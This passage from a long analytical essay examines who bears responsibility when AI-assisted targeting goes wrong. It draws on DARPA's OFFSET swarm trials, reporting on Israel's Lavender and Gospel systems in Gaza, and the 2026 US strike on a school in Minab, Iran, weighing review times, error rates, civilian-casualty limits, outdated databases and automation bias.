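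This is weak evidence of what an ordinary officer could manage. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. The researchers also could not measure visual workload, because their eye tracker did not fit with the commanders' virtual-reality headsets. They instead used an average from a model of another task, so a burst of hard visual work could not have raised that part of a commander's score, even though he spent his shift studying a three-dimensional map.

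Before each mission, the team wrote a plan with several phases. The commander started each phase and then sent groups of robots on further tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building. He could let the software choose which robots to send. Adams compares these tasks to the plays that a quarterback calls in American football. The commander's workload rose while he prepared a play and dropped once he had issued it. Starting a phase took one press of a button and hardly affected his workload.

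He did not have to judge whether anything was a lawful target. DARPA had placed printed codes around the training site to represent enemies, civilians, bombs and pieces of intelligence. When a robot read a code, the system looked it up in a table and triggered any required response. The trial showed that two experts could direct a hundred robots without becoming exhausted, but it didn't test whether they could recognise a hospital in a real setting, where buildings have no reliable labels.

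Northrop Grumman's results show that judging what robots find can take far longer than directing them. Its swarm detected about 600 of DARPA's planted items in roughly 20 minutes of flying, or one every two seconds. Not all of them represented possible targets, but if they had, reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken one person 100 hours.

The phrase "single operator" also leaves out many people. Adams and colleagues describe team members who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and set up the computer that passed orders to the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its swarm commander set the objectives and wrote the plan but did not directly command the swarm. A separate operator tracked the situation, reported intelligence and recommended tactics. A team running an armed swarm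 could add someone whose only job was to judge targets, but that person would be just as short of time.

The number of robots one person can handle depends on the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm, as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones, in which one drone vanished, and asked which colour it had been. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank slightly from one clip to the next, but it fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight drones or more. After the swarm shrank slightly, people still reported some of the strain of the larger swarm. The task is far from targeting, since a computer could easily notice a missing drone, but the results suggest that an average number of strikes per hour may hide the moments when a supervisor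 is most likely to miss something.

### What the supervisor of a swarm decides

The small drones in the OFFSET trials could fly for 10 to 20 minutes before they needed new batteries. If one person had to approve every attack by a swarm of 100 such drones, and each drone attacked once per flight, he would have at most 12 seconds per attack. He could not approve anything if he lost contact with the drones, which happened regularly in the trials when buildings blocked the signal.

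If a swarm is to attack faster than its supervisor can decide on each strike, he has to make his decisions beforehand. He chooses its task, such as destroying air-defence radars, and the area and period in which it may attack. He also sets limits, which might include a maximum number of attacks, places to avoid and conditions for stopping. After that, he can watch and perhaps call the drones back, but the software applies his instructions to each object it finds.

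The war in Ukraine shows that a large drone attack can still have a human pilot for each drone, and also why armed forces are moving away from that arrangement. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine released about 100 drones that it had smuggled close to Russian airbases. According to Burak Oktenli's Lieber Institute article, each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so no one had to supervise a hundred at once. But jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, and both Ukraine and Russia have been automating more of the work of finding a target and steering into it.

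As software takes over, where human judgment enters depends on how the drones work together. Oktenli describes small Ukrainian teams, early in the war, whose members explicitly confirmed attacks. Analysts have often described Russia's long-range strikes as coordinated by one lead element that the rest follow. A single decision then governs many attacks, and if the enemy deceives the lead element, all the followers act on the same mistake. Oktenli would ask whether the person who set the lead element's instructions understood what the followers would do.

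Deciding in advance does have one advantage. The supervisor makes fewer decisions, so he can spend longer on each. If he spends an hour studying the area before launching a swarm of 100 drones, he can compare recent images with the map, find the schools and clinics, and ask when someone last checked the no-strike list. He would learn much less by spending that hour looking at 100 separate pictures for 36 seconds each.

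*Meaningful Human Command* compares this arrangement with "mission command", in which a commander states the goal and how much risk he accepts, then lets his subordinates decide how to achieve it. Most Western militaries say they already command people this way. But mission command depends on trust and a shared understanding of the purpose, and the paper finds that machines can meet several of its principles only in some circumstances. A lieutenant ordered to attack a barracks who sees ambulances outside can work out that his commander would not want him to continue, whereas a drone will stop only if its software recognises the ambulances and someone has set it to stop for them.

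If a swarm had destroyed the hospital, the commander might never have seen a picture of it or known that it existed. But he would have known that he was sending the swarm over a city, for how long, and with a database that perhaps nobody had checked since before the war. An investigator could fairly ask why he hadn't chosen a smaller area or required approval before the drones attacked any building that nobody had recently confirmed as military.

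## What did human review amount to in Gaza?

In its war in Gaza, Israel used two AI decision-support systems, Lavender and the Gospel, to help find targets. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that human review of a Lavender target could take as little as 20 seconds and could not catch the software's most common mistake. The Israeli military denies this. If the officers are right, the people who decided how little a reviewer had to check bear the most responsibility.

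The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. That is about 320 a day, close to the American daily average in Iran in 2026.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings as targets, while Lavender identifies people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier report that the Gospel produced targets "almost automatically". The claims about 20-second reviews and a 10 percent error rate apply only to Lavender.

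### From a score to a bombed house

Those claims come from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication, Local Call. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military trained Lavender on data about known members, and the system then searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what such a system might count against someone, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

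Lavender marked anyone who scored above a cutoff as a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, which is not the number Israel attacked. The list changed whenever officers moved the cutoff.

In earlier wars, before an attack on a man in his home, officers had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. They could do this because the list held only a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such attacks, including thousands of junior members whom it had never routinely tracked. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence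 behind each name.

To verify the identity of a suspected junior militant, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. An officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the man entered his family's home. If the expected civilian deaths fell within a preset limit, aircraft could bomb the house, usually at night. Sometimes they bombed it after the man had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

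B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male could not catch this. Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. An officer who read the underlying intelligence might have noticed some of these errors, whereas the hospital's folder contained no clue. Gaza therefore gives premise 3 only limited support. The officers' checks did not reveal the fault, but by their account this was because the army had asked them to check so little.

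The number of targets doesn't explain the 20-second reviews either. Reviewing fifty targets for 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. At ten minutes each, it would take a little over eight hours, which one officer could manage in a day if he had no other duties. At that same pace, 37 people working 12-hour shifts could have checked all 37,000 names in about two weeks.

If a full investigation under the old process took even ten hours per person, the list would have occupied about 2,200 analysts for the same two weeks. So premise 2 is plausible if "examine" means investigating to the standard that Israel used to apply to senior commanders, but not if it means looking briefly at the evidence. One officer who defended the practice told +972 that it wasn't worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant, which is a judgement about priorities that someone could be asked to justify.

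### How wrong was Lavender?

If one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake. The true figure could be higher. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and government ministries, and an affiliated person is not necessarily a lawful target. B. also said that his unit lowered the cutoff on days when it ran short of targets, and a sample taken at one cutoff can't show how accurate the software was at a lower one. He said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.

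The 10 percent also describes the people on a list, not the strikes that officers approved, so it is not quite an error rate in the sense used so far. Strikes on a house that the target had left would add errors. Other checks might have reduced errors by removing some wrongly marked people before an attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

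### What the Israeli military says

Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A longer statement from the IDF (2024), first published that June, describes how the military selects targets and approves strikes. The Gospel suggests buildings for an analyst to look at, and Lavender organises information about members of armed groups. A human analyst must independently examine the evidence before identifying anything or anyone as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. Israeli procedures require a separate assessment of the military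 advantage and expected harm to civilians for each strike, and do not allow commanders to approve strikes by category.

The IDF's account mostly describes rules. A rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show how long they took or how often they disagreed with the software, and the IDF gives no figures for either. B. and his colleagues said the army had authorised the short check, so the two accounts differ over what the army permitted, as well as whether officers followed its rules.

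Someone could be held responsible for the 20-second reviews on either account. If Israeli procedures required a proper examination throughout, an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds broke them, and his superiors could discipline him. If the army had authorised the short check, whoever authorised it could be made to justify it. An investigator would have to look for a fault that no reasonable check would have found only if analysts had examined every target carefully.

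### How strong is the evidence?

All six officers are anonymous. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's April 2024 report is not independent confirmation. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, two described the limits on civilian deaths, and only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds.

The officers' accounts do not fully agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. Others said the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks in. If both are right, officers used that approval much less than the 37,000 figure suggests, or they relied on Lavender before they had the approval. B. saw some value in the software. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

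Some of the evidence comes from the military itself. +972 obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified as "Col. Yoav". He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said of its output, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military has no system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But the colonel was talking about an operation in 2021, and he too said that people make the final decisions.

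*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides therefore agree that the tools exist and that analysts used them. They disagree about what Lavender's output meant and how much checking followed, and accountability depends on both points.

By April 2024, according to +972's sources, the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to attack in their homes, partly because of American pressure. Bombing had also destroyed or damaged most homes in Gaza and displaced most of their residents, so software that linked a man to his house was less useful.

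### Decisions that covered thousands of strikes

According to the officers, the most important choices were made before anyone looked at a particular name. The table lists what +972's sources said about those choices, and it covers only suspected junior militants.

| Choice | Reported setting | What remained for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be attacked at home | Any member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank | No judgement of the man's importance |
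| What score makes someone a target | A cutoff, lowered when targets ran short | Whether the name was on the list |
| How many wrong names to tolerate | About one in ten | No duty to look for them |
| What to check about identity | Whether the target is male | About 20 seconds' work |
| How many civilians may die | Up to 15 or 20 per target, at first | Whether the estimate was within the limit |
| Which weapon to use | Unguided bombs, to save expensive ones | Whether the building was suitable |

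The limits on civilian deaths were much higher when the target was a senior commander. The officers said that the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one man, and about 300 in an attack on Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade.

If a force bombs the homes of 1,000 junior militants under a limit of 15 civilian deaths per home, it may kill up to 15,000 civilians without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to five would reduce that maximum by 10,000, more than any officer could by being more careful with his own few dozen targets. B. said the army cut the limit from 15 to five after the first week. This made it difficult to attack men whose whole families were at home, and the army later raised the limit again.

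The error rate makes the same limit harder to defend. The law of war weighs civilian deaths against the military advantage of an attack. If 100 of those 1,000 men were not militants, the force could kill up to 1,500 other people in the men's homes and gain no military advantage from killing the men it had marked. An officer comparing estimated civilian deaths with the limit could not tell which homes these were.

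American forces also set limits in advance, but a commander had to refer any strike that reached the limit to a superior. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State group, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. For a low-level enemy commander, the limit was typically zero. According to the Israeli officers, a limit of 15 or 20 worked as permission to strike, and nobody had to weigh the individual target against the family at risk. The IDF says its commanders always weigh the two.

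These choices are also evidence against part of premise 3. Whoever approved the use of Lavender after seeing the sample knew that about one in ten names was wrong, though not which ones. A senior officer who had read the sample could not truthfully say that nothing he examined had revealed a problem. This doesn't settle whether a court could convict someone for accepting a known error rate, or how much moral blame belongs to people who set a policy.

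Officers below the senior ranks made some of these decisions. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it had been a serious decision, and said such decisions "were not made at high levels". B. described constant pressure from superiors, who shouted for more targets. An investigator would therefore have to examine both the officer who added people to the system and the superiors who demanded more targets.

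The approving officers could say in their defence that the army had told them to treat Lavender's selections almost as orders, so automation bias alone does not explain their deference. Scharf and Bazzy argue that insisting on human oversight where it is ineffective can distract from other remedies, including technical safeguards and bans on some weapons.

### The World Central Kitchen strike

On 1 April 2024, two days before +972 published its investigation, Israeli drones hit three vehicles belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers. The charity said that it had coordinated the convoy's movements with the military and that its logo was visible on the vehicles' roofs.

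Four days later the IDF published its findings in *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024). Israeli forces had seen a gunman on an aid truck, and then a second. After the convoy left a warehouse, a commander wrongly assumed the gunmen were in the cars accompanying it. The investigation found that the attack seriously violated Israeli procedures. Israel Hayom's *IDF dismisses 2 officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024) adds that a colonel authorised the strikes because a major, looking at grainy drone footage, thought someone in the convoy was armed.

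The military dismissed the major, who was the brigade's fire support commander, and the colonel, who was the brigade's chief of staff. It reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. The military identified the officers only by post, but Al-Monitor (2024) named the colonel as Nochi Mendel and the head of Southern Command as Yaron Finkelman.

The reprimand of Finkelman bears on premise 1. The military cited his "overall responsibility" and did not claim that he had known about the convoy or approved the attack. A general can therefore be disciplined for a strike he did not examine, at least when his own army is willing to do it.

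Nothing in the military's findings suggests that Lavender or the Gospel played any part. The investigators had a few vehicles, drone footage, identifiable officers and a procedure that those officers had broken. Six of the seven dead came from Britain, Australia, Poland and Canada, and their governments also wanted answers.

The same investigators would see the bombing of a suspected junior militant's home, as +972's sources describe it, very differently. Suppose an officer confirms that the target is male, finds that estimated civilian deaths are under the limit and approves the strike. If the man was only using a militant's old phone, a family has died by mistake, but the officer has done everything the army asked of him. The IDF assigns its Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, which investigated the convoy strike, to examine "exceptional operational incidents", and this strike might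 not count as exceptional under a policy that expected such deaths.

### Investigations since 2024

On 19 August 2026 the Israeli military announced decisions in five cases. It had passed about 150 reviewed incidents to its prosecutors since the war began. Even if all of them were air strikes, that would be one for every 147 targets Israel had hit by mid-December 2023, and the war continued long after that.

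Prosecutors opened criminal investigations in two of the five cases. One concerns Hind Rajab, a five-year-old girl whom Israeli troops killed in 2024 along with relatives in the same car and two paramedics sent to rescue her. The other concerns 15 emergency and aid workers killed in March 2025. WXXI News' *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026) describes these as the military's first criminal investigations into the conduct of its troops in Gaza. Rights groups told Al-Monitor (2026) that such cases rarely lead to convictions.

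Prosecutors declined to investigate the other three cases, which were the World Central Kitchen strike and two attacks that killed Doctors Without Borders staff. As reported, none of the five cases was an attack on a suspected militant's home. The announcement did not mention the August 2025 strikes on a hospital in southern Gaza that killed five journalists, which Israel had promised to investigate.

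Prosecutors concluded that the commanders' decisions about the convoy "did not raise reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct". The Israeli foreign ministry, quoted in JNS's *Senior House Democrat*, said independent prosecutors had applied the legal threshold and the military had already taken significant disciplinary measures. The military said the convoy had left its agreed route. World Central Kitchen called the military's account untrue and asked for an independent investigation, according to CityNews' *Canada silent as Israel clears itself in death of aid workers* (2026).

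The military's disciplinary measures did not satisfy the victims' governments. Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, said the dismissals and reprimands were not sufficient accountability. Britain, Australia and Canada jointly called the decision "shameful", and Poland asked Israel to cooperate with Polish investigations, according to The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026). A week later, the commander who had ordered the strike, one of the officers disciplined, said he was "not sorry", according to Zhang's *Israeli Commander Says He’s “Not Sorry” For Ordering WCK Strike* (2026).

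Unlike an inquiry into a strike on a single convoy, an inquiry into Lavender would need the order that let officers adopt the lists, the results of the sample, and the records of each change to the cutoff and the civilian limits. Investigators could then ask the people who approved the order and the changes what they expected to happen.

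## Who could have prevented the Minab school strike?

The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the closest real case to the hypothetical hospital. A military record listed the school as a naval facility, and nobody corrected it before a fast campaign that used AI to help choose targets. People in several offices had a chance to prevent the strike. According to anonymous officials, an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, and senior commanders bypassed warnings that their information was old.

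Most of what is known about decisions inside the Pentagon comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. CNN's account of the warnings rests on three unnamed sources. Anyone can check the satellite images, and a UN fact-finding mission has reported its own conclusions.

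### The attack and its victims

The missiles hit on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, places it between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were present. Most were girls aged 7 to 12. The school shared a block with naval buildings of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which were a lawful target.

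Fragments at the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children (cited in Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The sources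 disagree mainly about the number of children, so different ways of counting adults cannot fully explain the gap.

### Ten years with the wrong label

The school building was once part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Gizmodo reports that NBC News dates the separation earlier, to roughly 15 years before the strike. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had been visible online for years.

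Any analyst who looked at the site after that could have questioned its military label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the imagery dates from about 2019, after the painted walls and the pitch had appeared, and someone who examined it closely might have recognized a school.

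One analyst did notice changes, as early as 2019, and logged remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the main military database, so the remarks never reached the officers who later chose the targets. It is unclear whether the analyst recognised a school. The Decoder's headline describes "a note saying one was a school", while the officials Bloomberg cites mention only remarks about modifications. An analyst who had recognised a school could have contacted the people who maintained the database, but it isn't publicly known whether this one tried.

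The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the database, called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. The officials in charge of MIDB and MARS may not have known about the school in Minab, but they had more than five years' notice that the database had serious faults.

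In February 2026 the DIA still labeled the school as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command used that label to create the coordinates for the strike. Just Security's analysis argues that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander who approved the strike all shared the DIA's duty to verify the target. The lawyers were the least likely to find the mistake if they relied on the same record. The targeting officers could have asked for a current image, which would have shown the fence and the playground.

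Central Command could also have asked intelligence agencies to vet the target, but it is unclear whether it did. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

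Early reports suggested that a different mistake was possible. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether US forces had hit the school by accident or had mistaken it for the depot. Later accounts suggest the old label was the cause. Only the full inquiry report could show who put the building on the list and how.

### Warnings that the data was old

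In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried alerts that information about Iranian targets was years old and needed to be checked again. CNN's three sources said senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The reports do not name the commanders.

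*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that staff had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order helps a force find missile launchers but does little to protect civilians in a building whose use has changed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران* adds that President Donald Trump ordered the war to begin before staff had finished updating the data on thousands of targets.

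The sources do not claim that the commanders knew about the school. In the commanders' defence, an alert that appears on a great many records does not help anyone find the wrong ones, and clearing every alert might have delayed the whole attack. But they could have postponed only the strikes on fixed sites with old records until somebody had looked at a recent picture of each one. This would have sacrificed some surprise, because people and equipment can leave a building once a war has started. They could still have struck the naval base, since the school was a separate building.

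If CNN's sources are right, premise 3 is false in this case. The commanders had seen a reason to check before they approved the strike, although it did not show what a check would find. An investigator could ask each commander which alerts he saw, what he thought they meant and why he went ahead.

### What staff expected from Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the Maven Smart System's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. They might have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which would be a form of automation bias.

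Their superiors could have made sure that everyone knew what the software did and did not check. Palantir may also have been able to correct the misunderstanding, because its staff at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, who keep the software running, include former senior military officials. There is no public evidence that any of them knew what the staff at Central Command believed.

Palantir denies fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Palantir does not answer for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software was to blame. Nobody has published any such evidence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, and that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contracts say.

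After the strike, Palantir built functions into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies a person may have missed. Someone familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the Pentagon might have been able to get such a check before the war if it had asked for one. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since a product can lack a feature simply because nobody ordered it.

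The story about Maven is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the target-development platform warned that the data was old, a lack of warnings in Maven could have misled only people who had not seen those alerts or not taken them seriously. The public accounts do not establish whether the staff who trusted Maven and the commanders who bypassed the alerts saw the same information. This matters for assigning blame, because a junior officer who never saw an alert has a much better excuse than a commander who dismissed one.

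### A team of ten cut to one

Central Command had a team whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. The Biden administration had built up such teams after an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians. The teams mapped the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and proposed ways to attack it that were less dangerous to them. By the time of the Minab strike, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it had reviewed the site.

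Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the cuts after hearing the case against them. He polled top commanders about the programme soon after taking office in 2025, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command, and C.Q. Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urged him not to slash it. Opponents of the cuts argued that the staff were critical to preventing risks to civilians before strikes. Politico attributes this account to Wes Bryant, formerly the Pentagon's chief of civilian harm assessments, and two unnamed people.

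Reports differ on the size of the cuts across the Pentagon. Politico reports that staff fell from 200 to fewer than 40, while Bloomberg reports a cut of roughly 90 percent across several teams, to fewer than 20. Defense One reported in August that criticism over civilian deaths might lead to a partial reversal of the cuts.

The team was short-staffed, and officials cited by Bloomberg said there had also been a decision not to involve it in planning and operations. The one remaining member could have checked a handful of doubtful sites if asked, but spending even ten minutes on each of the first day's targets would have taken that person two weeks. Ten people could have done it in less than a day and a half, though a serious study of the civilians around each target would have taken much longer.

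Reviews by the team were not mandatory but had become routine. A review might not have saved the school, because the team could have relied on the DIA's label, as others did. But a map of nearby civilian buildings has little value if it leaves out schools, and this school was easy to find outside the military database.

### The order to strike hard and fast

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left planners less time to finalise targets, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. They said planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target. Senior Pentagon officials also pressed Central Command to supply targets quickly before and during the war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of the CNN report.

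In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to check old records, but the order for a huge opening attack gave them more targets to prepare.

Admiral Brad Cooper, as head of Central Command, could have told the White House that his data was not ready. Trump could have waited, or accepted fewer targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether Cooper raised the problem or what Trump knew about the age of the data. Just Security's analysis explains that whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the time available. But the United States was choosing when to start the war, so it has a weak claim that it lacked time to check fixed sites.

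The timing also made the mistake deadlier. The same strike at night would probably have killed far fewer people, because the children would have been at home.

There may have been one more chance to intervene after the first missile. The principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room. Just Security's analysis describes three missiles in rapid succession. Bloomberg counts two, and the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* says they came 40 minutes apart. A long gap would fit the report that the principal called parents. Anyone on the American side who was watching the site might have seen children and stopped the next missile. If the crew had programmed and launched all the missiles beforehand and nobody reassessed the target, the commander who approved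 that plan had already given up the chance to stop the later ones.

### How much was due to AI?

The Minab building was falsely labeled because people failed to correct an old entry and to connect two computer systems. Without that failure, the building would not have been on the list, however fast Maven worked. This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

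In March, officials said an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the error. Officials cited by Bloomberg later said that over-reliance on AI had contributed to it. Both statements can be true, because the wrong classification was already in the data Maven received. The school site then emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. If staff trusted the recommendation because they thought the software had checked it, they gave an old mistake too much credibility.

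AI's speed may have mattered more. It let staff prepare a very large attack in very little time, and planners working by hand might have had to leave some sites for later. They might still have missed the school, since analysts had already missed it several times when they were not in a hurry.

The number of targets explains why the most senior commander might never have looked at the building himself, but it explains less about why nobody else did. Fourteen reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each target on the first day's list, using the alerts to decide where to begin. The number of targets became dangerous in combination with old records, a small civilian-harm team and an attack date that was not postponed for the checks.

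On this evidence, ordinary failure was the main cause. The demand for speed and volume then removed the chance to correct it. AI made that speed easier and gave some staff false confidence. The inquiry's full findings could change this ranking of causes, particularly if they show what Maven displayed about the site.

The officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many smaller decisions. This resembles the problem of many hands, but the people who made those decisions did not all know the same things. The 2019 analyst had recorded the change and may reasonably have thought that someone would act on it. The commanders who bypassed the alerts knew their data was old when they approved the strikes, so on the available evidence they have the most to explain. Hegseth's senior officers had told him what the civilian-harm teams were for, although nobody has shown that a full team would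 have caught this error.

Premise 4, that nobody else could have caught the fault, is therefore false for Minab. Just Security's analysis suggests that a uniformed officer might be charged with dereliction of duty, which does not require proof that he meant to hit a school. Prosecutors would still have to tie a particular failure to a particular person. The charge does not apply to civilians such as Hegseth or Palantir's staff.

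### What the Pentagon did afterwards

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which pointed to the same conclusion. In the third stage, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and they called the omission unprecedented for such an important strike.

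One of those sources linked the delay to the embarrassment caused by a third-stage DIA assessment in 2025, which contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The first source replied that both could have been done at the same time.

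Cooper ordered the inquiry, and the Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted his findings to Central Command in April. The US official said the delay since then was due to a need to examine the strike further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although the information could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

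Under this arrangement, the command that carried out the strike also controls the report about it. The general may have been fully independent, but neither the public nor the victims' families can judge his work while Central Command holds the report.

Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In June he said "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. That doubt is hard to believe given the detail officials have given reporters. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper at a hearing in May that the United States used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it still needed to investigate how to prevent them.

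### The UN mission's finding

Without waiting for the Pentagon, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reported. The finding, in an 18-page report to the Human Rights Council, covers the Minab strike and another that day in Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 people.

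The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The second conclusion is more serious because carelessness alone does not normally amount to a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

Cooper had told Congress that the school lay on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ. According to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, the mission found that the school was a civilian object, with no evidence of military use that day. The newspaper is close to the Iranian state, but commercial satellite images also show the school separated from the base. Iran has its own duties, and Amnesty International said Iranian authorities should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. If they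 failed to do so, that would not excuse an attack on a school.

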